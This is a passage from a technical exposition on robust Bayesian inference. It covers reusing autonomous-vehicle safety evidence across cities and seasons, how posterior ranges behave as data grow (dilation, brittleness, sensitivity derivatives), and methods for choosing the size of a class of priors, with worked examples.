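A safety record from one city may not apply in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A, enough to support the 95% claim there. The assessor is confident, but not certain, that city B is no more dangerous. If the assessor were certain, the vehicle would need no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in city B, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the distance required in city A.

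The 69 million miles relied on the assessor's 90% confidence that the vehicle met its goal in city A. The assessor has stated no such confidence directly for city B, only that the vehicle is probably no worse there than in city A. The last figure therefore doesn't show that the assessor would do better by ignoring city A and starting again.

More evidence from the old conditions can even weaken the bound for the new ones. A very long safe record in city A is most probable if city A is exceptionally safe. The worst prior pairs every exceptionally safe rate in city A with a rate in city B that is just too high, so a longer safe record in A makes that combination more probable.

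Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season separately, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 of 0.844 with no winter evidence and 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

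Both confidence figures are too high for a worst case. With no winter evidence, the two-point calculation for a single environment gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior meets all the stated conditions and gives 0.847:

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
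| 0.1 | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 |

The paper also reports that the benefit of winter evidence levels off. Under this prior, more winter evidence can lower confidence in the claim, as in the two-city example. After 10,000 failure-free winter scenarios and the same 200 in summer, confidence is only 0.755, because the long winter record shifts probability toward the last row, where the vehicle never fails in winter but fails too often in summer.

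## What happens to the posterior range as data accumulate

As data accumulate, the range of the posterior mean over a class of priors usually shrinks toward a single value. The range of the posterior probability of a 95% interval often does not shrink, and its lower end falls to zero when the contamination can be any distribution. The derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior, which measures how fast the posterior moves when the prior starts to change, can grow without limit. Bayesians often argue that enough data make the prior irrelevant, but for a whole class of priors this is true only of some quantities.

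The running example shows the first two effects. Suppose we now have n independent measurements, each normal with mean θ and variance 1, and their average is 1 for every n. This average agrees well with the base prior, so prior–data conflict has little effect. The base posterior is normal with mean n/(n + ½) and variance 1/(n + ½). Its standard deviation is about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the three sample sizes below. "Interval" means the central 95% interval of the base posterior, which gets shorter as n grows.

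| Class | Quantity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, k = 2 | Width of range of posterior mean | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 0.00055 |
| Density ratio, k = 2 | Probability of interval | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.905 to 0.974 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1, any q | Width of range of posterior mean | 0.121 | 0.029 | 0.0045 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1, any q | Probability of interval | 0.715 to 0.983 | 0.238 to 0.998 | 0.031 to above 0.999 |
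| Contamination, ε = 0.1, q unimodal with mode 0 | Width of range of posterior mean | 0.017 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1, q unimodal with mode 0 | Probability of interval | 0.937 to 0.958 | 0.938 to 0.958 | 0.938 to 0.958 |

### Density-ratio classes

DeRobertis and Hartigan proved that, for large samples, the range of a posterior mean is the posterior mean under the upper measure U, plus or minus α posterior standard deviations. The constant α depends on how far apart U and the lower measure L are.

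For a constant ratio k and a normal posterior, α takes a few lines to find. Let z be the distance of θ from the base posterior mean, in base posterior standard deviations, so that z has a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The extreme prior again jumps by a factor of k at the highest posterior mean, here α, so the weighted distances above and below α must balance:

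k ∫_(z > α) (z − α) φ(z) dz = ∫_(z < α) (α − z) φ(z) dz.

Working out the integrals gives

k[φ(α) − α(1 − Φ(α))] = φ(α) + αΦ(α),

or (k − 1)φ(α) = α[k − (k − 1)Φ(α)]. For k = 2 this becomes φ(α) = α(2 − Φ(α)). At α = 0.276 both sides equal 0.384, so the posterior mean can move by about 0.28 standard deviations either way. The constant grows slowly with k: it is 0.90 for k = 10 and 1.72 for k = 100.

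The range of the posterior mean shrinks because the posterior standard deviation shrinks. Walter noted that the ratio U/L does not shrink. The odds on the 95% interval can therefore still double or halve however many measurements are made, and the range of the interval's probability stays the same.

The range stays this wide because different priors produce its extremes as n grows. At n = 100, the prior that gives the highest posterior mean doubles the base density above θ = 1.023. After 10,000 measurements with the same average, that cutoff is more than two standard deviations above the posterior mean, and the same prior raises the mean by only 0.03 standard deviations. Another prior in the class, with its jump closer to the new posterior mean, still raises it by 0.28 standard deviations. Any fixed prior whose density is continuous and positive near θ = 1 is eventually almost flat over the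 region where the posterior is concentrated, as in Savage's potato example.

When U/L varies with θ, the width of the posterior range in large samples depends on the ratio near the true value. Walter observes that, for a normal L and a flat U that touches it at zero, imprecision falls with n if the sample mean equals the prior mean and otherwise stays roughly constant. In the running example, the ratio is exp(θ²/4). If the measurements average 0, the ratio near the data approaches 1 and the interval's probability converges to 0.95. If they average 1, the ratio approaches 1.28 and the range settles at 0.937 to 0.961. If they average 3, the ratio approaches 9.5 and the range settles at 0.667 to 0.994.

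### Contamination classes

With an arbitrary q, the range of the posterior mean still shrinks to zero, though slightly more slowly than the posterior standard deviation. The location of the extreme point mass is again a balance between distance from the data and likelihood. It lies a few standard deviations from the data, and that number grows like √(log n), so the width of the range is of order √(log n / n).

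The interval's lower probability behaves much worse. A point mass just outside the interval has about 15% of the peak likelihood however large n is. The marginal likelihood under the base prior, on the other hand, averages over values of θ that the data have mostly ruled out. The ratio of the peak likelihood to this average is 18 at n = 100, 182 at n = 10,000 and 1,816 at n = 1,000,000, growing like √n. At the largest sample size, the odds on a point mass at the edge are therefore about

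(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.147 × 1,816 ≈ 30,

which leaves the base posterior only about 3% of the probability.

The data still locate θ precisely. The lower probability of a fixed interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1, tends to 1. The usual 95% interval, which shrinks as data accumulate, needs only a modest extension to have a lower probability of 95%. Instead of 1.96 posterior standard deviations to either side, it must reach 2.8 at n = 100, 3.5 at n = 10,000 and 4.1 at n = 1,000,000. The exact 95% attached to the usual interval depends on excluding point masses.

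When q is restricted, the range shrinks at a rate that depends on how rough q may be. Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, studied the gap between the highest posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that best fits the data. The gap is of order n^(−1/2) if the contaminating densities share an upper limit, and of order n^(−1) if their slopes also share a limit.

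This is because the data leave a window of plausible values about 1/√n wide. A density with an upper limit can still jump inside this window and shift the mean by a fixed fraction of the window's width. If the slope also has a limit, the density can change across the window only by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the shift is about 1/√n of the window's width, or about 1/n.

Sivaganesan also shows that when q is unimodal with a fixed mode below the true value, the gap between the highest posterior mean and the base value is of order 1/n. The lowest posterior mean approaches the base value more slowly, although Sivaganesan treats the results for it as similar. A density with its mode at 0 can drop abruptly near θ = 1, which pulls the mean down, but it cannot rise there. At n = 100, the highest posterior mean is 0.0013 above the base value and the lowest is 0.0156 below it. At n = 10,000,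 the highest is 0.00002 above and the lowest is 0.0016 below. The lower gap shrinks only about tenfold when n increases a hundredfold, so the whole range shrinks like n^(−1/2). Because of the same abrupt drops, the interval's probability continues to range from 0.938 to 0.958.

### The derivative of the posterior

Computing a full range is difficult in models with many parameters. Local sensitivity analysis instead asks how fast the posterior changes as the prior begins to move away from π0. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, divide the change in the posterior by the change in the prior, and take the limit as the change in the prior goes to zero. They mainly measure both changes by total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event. If the analyst mixes in a small share of q, the limit is

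[m(x | q) / m(x | π0)] × [distance between the posteriors under q and π0] / [distance between q and π0].

When q can be anything, the largest sensitivity is the peak likelihood divided by m(x | π0), the ratio that reached 1,816 above. For a d-dimensional parameter, this ratio grows like n^(d/2), because the posterior narrows like 1/√n in every direction. With ten parameters, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the sensitivity by ten billion. Taken literally, this would mean that the prior matters more and more as evidence accumulates.

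Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the same growth occurs without point masses, even in an arbitrarily small density-ratio neighborhood of the base prior. In their proof, they raise the prior density by a constant factor in a small region around the best-fitting value. In the running example, doubling the density within 0.001 of θ = 1 changes the prior by about 0.0004 in total variation. After 100 measurements, the same doubling changes the posterior by about 0.008, which is about 18 times as large but still small.

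Statisticians disagreed about whether the measure or the class of contaminating priors was the reason sensitivity could fail to vanish as data accumulate. Sivaganesan attributed the failure to the class. He measured sensitivity by the rate at which a posterior mean changes as ε increases from zero, and showed that with suitably bounded contaminating densities this measure shrinks at the same rates as the highest posterior mean. In a published comment on Sivaganesan's paper, Ruggeri welcomed the result, because a faulty measure would have meant rethinking the whole approach. Ruggeri added that removing point masses is not enough, and asked whether there is a largest class for which the sensitivity still vanishes.

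However, Sivaganesan also measures sensitivity differently, by tracking the change in one posterior mean instead of the whole posterior and not dividing that change by the size of the change in the prior. Doubling the prior density in a tiny region looks alarming only after that division.

Another result of Gustafson and Wasserman suggests that the choice of measure matters. They do two calculations for one parameter, both with the class of all normal priors. In the first, they add a small share of another normal prior to the base prior. The sensitivity grows like √n, since a very narrow normal distribution acts like a point mass. In the second, they multiply the base density by a small power of the ratio of the two densities, and replace total variation with a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. The sensitivity then shrinks like 1/n when the base prior and data model are normal.

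Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, puts contamination and density-ratio classes on one scale. Suppose the analyst adds a nonnegative function u to the base density. Its size is the p-th root of the average of (u/π0)^p under the base prior. With p = 1, only the total added probability counts, which gives a contamination class. With p = ∞, the largest relative increase counts, which gives a density-ratio class. The derivative of the posterior mean of one parameter then behaves like

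n^((d/p − 1)/2).

As data accumulate, the derivative goes to zero only if p is larger than the number of parameters d, so an analyst with more parameters has to consider a smaller class of changes to get this result. For one parameter, Gustafson favors p = 2. With p = 1 the derivative does not shrink, and with p = ∞ it eventually does not depend on whether the data agree with the prior. But p = 2 limits the average of (u/π0)², which is harder to explain to an expert than a share ε or a ratio k.

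The case p = 1 also shows how badly a derivative can predict a range. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, extrapolating from the derivative gives a rise in the posterior mean of up to about 0.11 at every sample size. The actual maximum rise is 0.063 at n = 100, 0.015 at n = 10,000 and 0.0023 at n = 1,000,000. The error arises because this extrapolation treats the posterior weight of a point mass as proportional to ε, but the weight can barely increase once it is close to 1.

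### Dilation

Learning can also cause dilation, in which the new range contains the old one and is wider, whatever the result. The doctor's test did not cause dilation, because only a positive result would widen the range. Under contamination with ε = 0.1, the probability of disease was between 0.9% and 10.9% before the test. The positive result gave a wider range, from 7.9% to 53.8%, but a negative result would have given a narrower one, from 0.05% to 0.7%. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

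Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, p, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability that the fair coin shows heads is exactly 0.5. Now someone reports only whether the two coins agree. They agree with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so

P(fair coin heads | agree) = 0.5p / 0.5 = p, and P(fair coin heads | disagree) = 1 − p.

Either report turns a probability of exactly 0.5 into a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

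Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a result of Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a bet costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if the fair coin shows heads. Its expected gain is 5 cents before the report, but after either report the lowest expected gain over the set is a loss of 35 cents. Someone who judges bets by their lowest expected gain would accept this one before the report and refuse it afterward. If they know this in advance, they have a reason not to hear the report.

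Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, contrast dilation with the theorems that priors "wash out" in the long run. They cite Seidenfeld and coauthors' argument that the short run is often of more interest. In the coin example, if the two people repeated the tosses a thousand times and heard only whether the coins agreed, they would still learn nothing about p, because the coins agree half the time for every p. More data remove prior imprecision about a quantity only if they carry information about it.

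### Brittleness

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows that a class of priors can leave the posterior answer completely undetermined, however many measurements there are. The unknown in its theorem is an entire probability distribution, not a number θ in a known model.

In a contamination class, a more precise measurement can widen the posterior range. Suppose a measurement must lie between 0 and 1, and the quantity of interest is the mean of its distribution. The base prior puts all its mass on the uniform distribution, ε is 0.1, and the contaminating prior q may favor any distribution on that interval. One measurement reads 0.5. If the reading is accurate to within 0.05, the posterior mean ranges from about 0.40 to 0.60. If it is accurate to within a millionth, the range is 0.004 to 0.996.

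q reaches the upper end by favoring a distribution that gives 0.4% probability to the value 0.5 and 99.6% to the value 1. The uniform distribution gives an interval two millionths wide a probability of 0.000002, so q's distribution makes the observation 2,000 times as probable. The posterior odds for q's distribution are about 222 to 1, and its mean is 0.998. Finer measurement makes the problem worse, because it lowers the probability of the data under the uniform distribution but not under q.

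Owhadi and colleagues fix a probability distribution for the first r moments (the averages of X, X², and so on up to the r-th power) and consider every prior on distributions that agrees with it. Unlike a contamination class, this class keeps no share of a base prior. As the measurements become more precise, the lowest posterior mean tends to 0 and the highest to 1. This holds for any r and any number of measurements, and the precision required does not depend on the number of measurements.

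The fixed probabilities for the moments must have a density, and they must give some probability to means close to 0 and close to 1. The first moment is the mean, so if the prior information restricts it to values between 0.4 and 0.6, no data can move its posterior average outside those limits. The paper omits this second condition when it first states the result.

An extreme prior can push the posterior estimate toward 1 by making the data improbable under distributions with a low mean. It replaces each of these distributions with one that has almost the same shape, and can have the same first r moments, but has almost no probability in tiny gaps around the observed values. The data are then far more probable under distributions with a high mean, so those distributions receive nearly all the posterior probability. More measurements do not prevent this, because the replacement distributions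 can have a gap around each one.

Owhadi and colleagues also give an example with a single parameter θ, uniform between 0 and 1. In their first model, one observation at 0.5 leaves the estimated mean of X at one half. The second model is the same except that, for θ below 0.999, the density is divided by a billion in a narrow gap around 0.5. The total variation distance between the models is proportional to the width of the gap, so it can be as small as one likes. But if the measurement is precise enough to place the observation inside the gap, the second model's estimate is close to 1.

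These priors depend on data that nobody has yet seen, so an obvious objection is that nobody would hold them. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would dismiss the whole method. Huber's point masses and the jumps in a density-ratio class do depend on the data, but the effect of this dependence varies by class. In the table above, the interval's probability stays between 0.905 and 0.974 in one class but can fall to 0.031 in another. An analyst can rule out the gaps and keep the method by choosing a smaller class.

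They also argue that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness. Suppose that no distribution under consideration makes the data more than A times as probable as any other. Updating by Bayes' theorem can then change the odds on any event by a factor of at most A. If A = 1, the answer is perfectly robust because we learn nothing from the data. If A is large, we can learn a great deal, but the choice of prior within the class can shift the odds in either direction by the same factor.

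In a 2015 post summarizing this work, Owhadi and Scovel describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. They say the posterior is robust if the priors in the class differ only in finitely many numbers, such as the mean and variance of a normal prior, but brittle under general conditions if the class fixes only finitely many features and leaves everything else free. In the discussion below the post, David Rohde suggested dividing the possible values into a few intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a coarse enough division restores robustness, but said it gives up some of the convergence that more precise data would allow.

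The statistician Christian Hennig asked there whether requiring smooth or unimodal densities would rule out the sudden drops, and added that Bayesians could avoid priors that "look silly". Owhadi and Scovel replied mainly about another kind of robustness, which concerns how the posterior behaves over repeated random samples of data. They conceded that a prior is robust in this sense if the parameter space is bounded, the model is correct and the prior gives some probability to the neighborhood of every parameter value. Their results suggest that when the model is wrong, even a smooth prior is not robust. Their reply leaves open how much smoothness would help when the data are fixed.

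### Why stability and brittleness are compatible

Sprungk's bound is consistent with the result above, although the two seem to conflict, because they involve different changes to the prior and different ways of measuring them. Under the bound, the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where 1/Z is the peak likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood.

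Owhadi and colleagues call two data models close if, for every parameter value, they give similar probabilities across all possible data. A tiny gap in one model hardly changes this distance, even if the observed data fall inside the gap. Sprungk compares the models' likelihoods at the observed data and averages the difference over the prior. By this measure, the two models in the example are far apart, because the gap removes nearly all the likelihood of the observation.

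Similarly, two priors that agree on the first r moments may put all their probability on disjoint sets of distributions, in which case their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Sprungk's bound on the distance between the posteriors is then 2/Z. Since Z cannot exceed 1, this bound is at least 2 and doesn't restrict the posteriors.

Stability in this sense is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In the running example, 2/Z is about 36 at n = 100 and 363 at n = 10,000. For two priors 0.01 apart, the theorem therefore limits the distance between the posteriors to 0.36 at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the bound is 3.63, which is too large to be useful.

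Sprungk explains why a bound of this kind has to weaken as data accumulate. Moving all of the base prior's probability between 0.95 and 1.05 to values far from the data changes the prior by only 0.022 in total variation. After 100 measurements that average 1, the posteriors from the original and altered priors are 0.38 apart. After 10,000, they are almost completely separate, because the first is concentrated at 1 and the second at 0.95 and 1.05. Theorems on the convergence of posteriors do not apply to the altered prior because it gives no probability to the region around the true value.

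Total variation exaggerates the practical difference here, since both posteriors place θ within about 0.05 of 1. A decision that needs θ only to the nearest tenth or so would be safe. Owhadi and Scovel conclude from this type of example that convergence depends on how much probability the prior puts very close to the truth, and that a tiny change to the prior can remove that probability. They quote the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, who wrote "The less said about this 'defence' the better" about the claim that moderate amounts of data make the prior unimportant.

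Owhadi and colleagues suggest that Bayesian inference may lack a stability condition like those that numerical methods for differential equations need, where too large a time step makes the computed solution meaningless. Owhadi and Scovel expect that such a condition would depend on how tightly the class limits the probability of the data and on how precise the measurements are. Sprungk's analysis of the data model is consistent with this. He obtains stability with a distance that controls the likelihood at every possible observation, and therefore limits how far the marginal likelihood can change. An expert would find such a limit much harder to justify than a few moments, because it has to cover every possible data set.

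## How the size of the neighborhood was chosen and defended

Bayes' theorem does not determine how large a class of priors should be. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) quotes Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who thought it important to know "what happens changing in a reasonable neighbourhood the assumed initial opinion". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as reasonable.

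Pericchi lists four criteria from Berger's overview for a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and possible to extend to many dimensions.

These criteria conflict. Pericchi judges that quantile classes are natural to elicit but contain very wild priors, and that in many dimensions they make sense only with restrictions on shape, which are harder to compute with. The number of questions also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. An expert who divides the range of each of ten parameters into four intervals would have to give probabilities for 4^10 combinations, about a million. Density-ratio classes are easy to compute with, but their bounds L and U can be very hard to assess. Parametric families, such as all normal priors with means between two limits, are easy to elicit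 and compute with but may be too narrow. Watson and Holmes ease the problem of dimension by starting from the posterior and varying only the distribution of the quantities that affect the decision.

Only the third criterion concerns size, and it sets a minimum but no maximum. The class of all priors would satisfy it, but Pericchi notes that the posterior probabilities from that class usually range from 0 to 1. An analyst therefore needs another reason to limit the class to a particular size.

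### ε as the error in a stated probability

Pericchi describes ε as the assessed amount of error in the base prior, which suggests choosing it by asking the expert how wrong the stated probabilities might be. If the expert gives an event a probability of 0.5 but would accept anything from 0.45 to 0.55, then ε = 0.1 reproduces that range.

The method works less well for probabilities away from 0.5. The doctor who puts the chance of disease at 1% but would accept anything from 0.5% to 2% needs ε = 0.5 to reach the lower figure, because contamination can't reduce the base probability below 1 − ε times its value. The upper figure needs an ε of only about 0.01. Setting ε = 0.5 covers the doctor's whole range but also allows a 50.5% chance of disease. When q can be any distribution, the range of prior probabilities is exactly ε wide for every event, and few experts' errors follow that pattern.

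Moreno and colleagues treat the expert's interval probabilities as exact and use ε instead to express doubt about the shape of the base prior within the intervals. An expert's estimate of the error in those probabilities would therefore not help in choosing ε.

Published examples mostly use round numbers for ε. Sivaganesan's calculations use 0.1, and so does Shyamalkumar's comparison of data models. Moreno and colleagues give no reason for using 0.2 in their main example, and Ruggeri gives none for using 0.1 when reproducing Shyamalkumar's results. The choice matters in the running example, where any q is allowed. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the lower bound on the posterior probability of the 95% interval from 0.862 to 0.773 at x = 1, and from 0.552 to 0.363 at x = 3.

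A better-founded reading of ε is the probability that the reasoning behind the base prior is wrong. The reliability assessors who wrote 1 − ε for the probability that a program has no faults could point to evidence, such as the record of similar products by the same developers. In economics, *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Giacomini and coauthors to average a model with a single prior and a model with a set of priors. The result is a contamination class in which ε is the weight on the model with the set of priors. In the simple case that Lim presents, the two models predict the data equally well, so no data can correct a badly chosen weight.

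### More doubt in the tails

Moreno and colleagues argue that a single ε misrepresents the uncertainty of most experts, who know more about the middle of a distribution than about its tails. They let ε depend on θ and recommend starting with about 0.1 in the middle and 0.4 in the tails.

If ε varies across the parameter space, the resulting prior may not have total probability 1. Suppose half the base probability is in the middle, where ε = 0.1, and half is in the tails, where ε = 0.4. The base prior loses 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, leaving 0.75. If the contaminating distribution q puts all its probability in the tails, it adds 0.4, and the total is 1.15. Moreno and colleagues prove that ε has to be constant when q can be any distribution. It can vary between intervals only if q must give each interval the same probability as the base prior.

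In their example about whether θ is below zero, they report a range 0.21 wide at x = 0 for a constant ε of 0.2. When they set ε to 0 between the base prior's quartiles and 0.5 outside them, the range narrows to 0.13. They suggest the second version is probably the more realistic measure of robustness.

That gain depends on trusting the base prior completely in the middle, where the answer to this question is most sensitive to the prior. The recommended values have much less effect. By direct calculation, a constant ε of 0.2 gives a width of 0.22, while an ε of 0.1 in the middle and 0.4 in the tails gives 0.19. The premise that tails are harder to elicit is plausible and matters a great deal for questions about extreme values, but it does not justify setting ε to zero anywhere.

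### Ranges for quantiles and observable events

Experts can also state ranges directly. In a 2011 thesis that Walter summarizes, Rinderknecht asked experts for probabilities and quantiles as intervals, then fitted the bounds L and U of a density-ratio class to the answers. This assumes that an expert who cannot give the 95th percentile exactly can still give two values it lies between. Walter reports that the posterior ranges in Rinderknecht's applications were very imprecise.

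A calculation with the running base prior suggests one reason. The prior's 95th percentile is 2.33. Suppose the expert says that the true 95th percentile is between 1.8 and 3.0, and the analyst uses a constant ratio k. The base prior gives a 1.7% chance that θ exceeds 3.0, but the class must include a prior that gives a 5% chance, since 3.0 could be the 95th percentile. This roughly triples the odds, so k must be at least 3.05. The posterior probability of the 95% interval then ranges from 0.86 to 0.98, and more data will not narrow this range.

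The same k applies to questions on which the expert may be much surer. With k = 3.05, the median of the prior can be anywhere between −0.97 and 0.97, though the expert expressed no doubt about the median. Letting L and U have different shapes can reduce this problem but requires more questions. Walter suggests combining Rinderknecht's elicitation with bounds that nearly touch for some value of θ and, as in Coolen's models, move closer together as data accumulate.

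Ruggeri recommends asking about observable events instead of parameters. An engineer may have no opinion about the parameter β that describes how a machine's failure rate changes with age, but can bound the chance that the machine runs for a year without failing. If M is a known constant, the probability of no failure up to time s is exp(−Ms^β) for a given β. A statement that this probability is between l and u therefore restricts the prior π for β to those that satisfy

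l ≤ ∫ exp(−Ms^β) π(β) dβ ≤ u.

Several such statements define a class with no ε or k to choose, so the engineer's statements alone determine its size. But a few bounds still allow priors concentrated on a handful of points. Requiring each prior to have a single peak excludes those, and Ruggeri gives the combination of bounds and a single peak as an example of a meaningful class whose ranges are hard to compute.

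### Familiar comparisons

Some neighborhoods contain every distribution π within a stated distance of the base distribution π0. The distance is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π/π0). Few people can judge whether a divergence of 0.1 is large, so statisticians translate it into a difference between two simpler distributions.

Robert McCulloch's 1989 calibration uses coins. For a divergence C, it finds the coin that is as far from a fair coin as π is from π0. Its chance of heads is

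½[1 + √(1 − e^(−2C))].

Roos, Martins and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, use two normal distributions with variance 1 and ask how far apart their means would have to be. They work mainly with another measure, the Hellinger distance h, for which the answer is √(−8 log(1 − h²)). For the KL divergence it is √(2C). The two translations compare as follows:

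| KL divergence C | Distance between normal means | Coin's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.99997 |

Shifting a prior by half a standard deviation produces the same KL divergence as mistaking a coin that lands heads 74% of the time for a fair one, though the shift may sound like a modest error and the mistake about the coin a careless one. Such comparisons make the divergence easier to picture, but the analyst still has to decide how wrong the base prior might be, and the answer may depend on which comparison they use. Watson and Holmes doubt that the coin comparison translates well to continuous distributions, and consider the calibration of the KL divergence an open problem.

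Neither comparison is reliable for rare events. A radius of C = 0.005 corresponds to shifting a normal distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the distribution's upper tail has a probability of one in a million, an upward shift of this size raises it to 1.6 in a million. But the KL neighborhood with the same radius also contains distributions that raise it to about 870 in a million. An analyst who accepts the radius because the shift seems harmless also accepts those distributions.

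Watson and Holmes suggest a rough upper limit on the radius for analyses that represent the posterior by a large random sample. The worst distribution in a KL neighborhood gives each sampled value a weight proportional to exp(λ × loss), where λ grows with the radius. They propose going no further than the radius at which 1% of the samples carry 99% of the weight. The divergence there is at least 4.5, the last row of the table, so the limit excludes very little.

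Roos and colleagues mostly avoid choosing a size. They change the parameters of a prior until it has moved by a small fixed distance, measure how far the posterior moves, and report the largest ratio of the posterior's movement to the prior's. In their examples the ratio hardly depends on the distance chosen. They apply this to lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish counties, using a model with one source of variation shared by neighboring counties and another specific to each county. The ratio is 1.57 for the prior on the county-specific variation, so the posterior moves further than the prior, and 0.36 for the prior on the shared variation. They conclude that the model has more components than the data can separate. The ratio helps identify priors that need attention, but it gives no posterior range and covers only changes within one family of distributions.

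### Differences that data could detect

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a statistical test to set the radius. As Watson and Holmes describe the method, the analyst works out how often a likelihood-ratio test on the available data would choose the wrong one of two models. The neighborhood contains the models for which this error rate, when they are compared with the base model, is at least, say, 10%. The premise is that an analyst should worry about models that the data could not have ruled out.

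For n normal measurements with variance 1, the error rate for telling apart two models whose means differ by d is Φ(−d√n/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The rate is 10% when d = 2.56/√n, which is 0.26 for 100 measurements and 0.026 for 10,000. Unlike a neighborhood with a fixed ε, this one shrinks as evidence accumulates. Its size still depends on the choice of 10%, and Watson and Holmes note that the error probability itself may be hard to calibrate.

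The method suits data models better than priors, because a neighborhood that included every prior that is hard to distinguish from the base prior would be too large to be useful. In the running example, the measurement X has a marginal standard deviation of √3, so two normal priors with the base variance are hard to tell apart until their means differ by 4.4, more than three times the base prior's standard deviation. Further measurements of the same θ can reduce this difference only to 3.6, because even exact knowledge of θ provides only a single draw from the prior.

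Lim studies classes of priors that data cannot distinguish, because each possible data set has the same marginal likelihood under every prior in the class. A test between two such priors is no better than guessing, so the criterion would never exclude any of them.

### Asking more only where it matters

An alternative is to start with a large class of priors and question the expert further only if the posterior range is too wide. Berger proposed using robustness calculations to guide elicitation in this way, and Liseo, Petrella and Salinetti developed a similar interactive approach. The premise is that an expert's time is limited and most details of a prior will not affect the answer.

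Moreno and colleagues' method of contaminating one interval at a time serves this purpose. They split the interval that produces the widest range at the point that narrows the overall range most. They also rank the intervals by a derivative of the posterior, which is easier to compute in complex problems and gives the same ranking in their example.

The procedure loses much of its justification if nobody asks the expert the extra question. Moreno and colleagues suggest taking the new probability from the base prior when the analyst is reasonably confident in that prior on the chosen interval. They do this when they split the middle interval at zero and give each half the 0.25 it already had under the base prior. The range then narrows because the analyst has assumed more, although the expert has said nothing new.

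The choice of question also depends on the data. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this and consider some dependence inherent in the idea. A more serious concern is that the analyst asks another question only when the range is wide. If the range is narrow because the first class left out plausible priors, the analyst will stop there, so the method needs a first class that is too large rather than too small.

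### The smallest ε that changes the conclusion

The analyst can also avoid stating a size in advance by working backward from the conclusion. Suppose a decision requires that an interval with base posterior probability P0 have a probability of at least t for every prior in the class. Setting Huber's lower bound equal to t and solving for ε gives

ε / (1 − ε) = (P0 − t)m / (ts),

where m is the marginal likelihood under the base prior and s is the highest likelihood outside the interval. For the running 95% interval and t = 0.90, the right-hand side is m/(18s).

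The table gives the smallest ε at which the lower probability reaches 0.90, both when q is unrestricted and when q must have a single peak at zero. The last row gives the corresponding k for a constant density ratio.

| Class | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, any q: ε | 0.057 | 0.0085 | 0.0005 |
| Contamination, q unimodal with mode 0: ε | 0.67 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| Density ratio: k | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

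The analyst now only has to say whether their doubt about the base prior is larger or smaller than the figure in the table, which is easier than naming an exact ε. If q can be any distribution, the conclusion at x = 3 holds only if the analyst is more than 99% sure of the entire base prior, which hardly anyone could claim. The same calculation, starting from a regulator's limit on the probability of failure, gave the largest ε that the limit allows.

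The answer still depends on which q are allowed. An analyst with 5% doubt would reject the conclusion at x = 3 if q can be anything and accept it if q must be unimodal. The constant-ratio class gives the same threshold in every column because it does not respond to prior–data conflict.

Watson and Holmes apply this approach to decisions by increasing the radius of a KL neighborhood until the best action under the base model might no longer be best. In one fictitious example, the choice is between funding a vaccine and continuing with existing treatment. Existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more, and a very small radius is enough to make vaccination the better choice in the worst case. Watson and Holmes then perturb the model by giving the posterior samples random weights, which are as likely to favor low losses as high ones. Existing treatment remains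 the more likely choice even when these perturbations are large. How fragile the decision seems therefore depends on whether the analyst considers the worst nearby model or a typical one.

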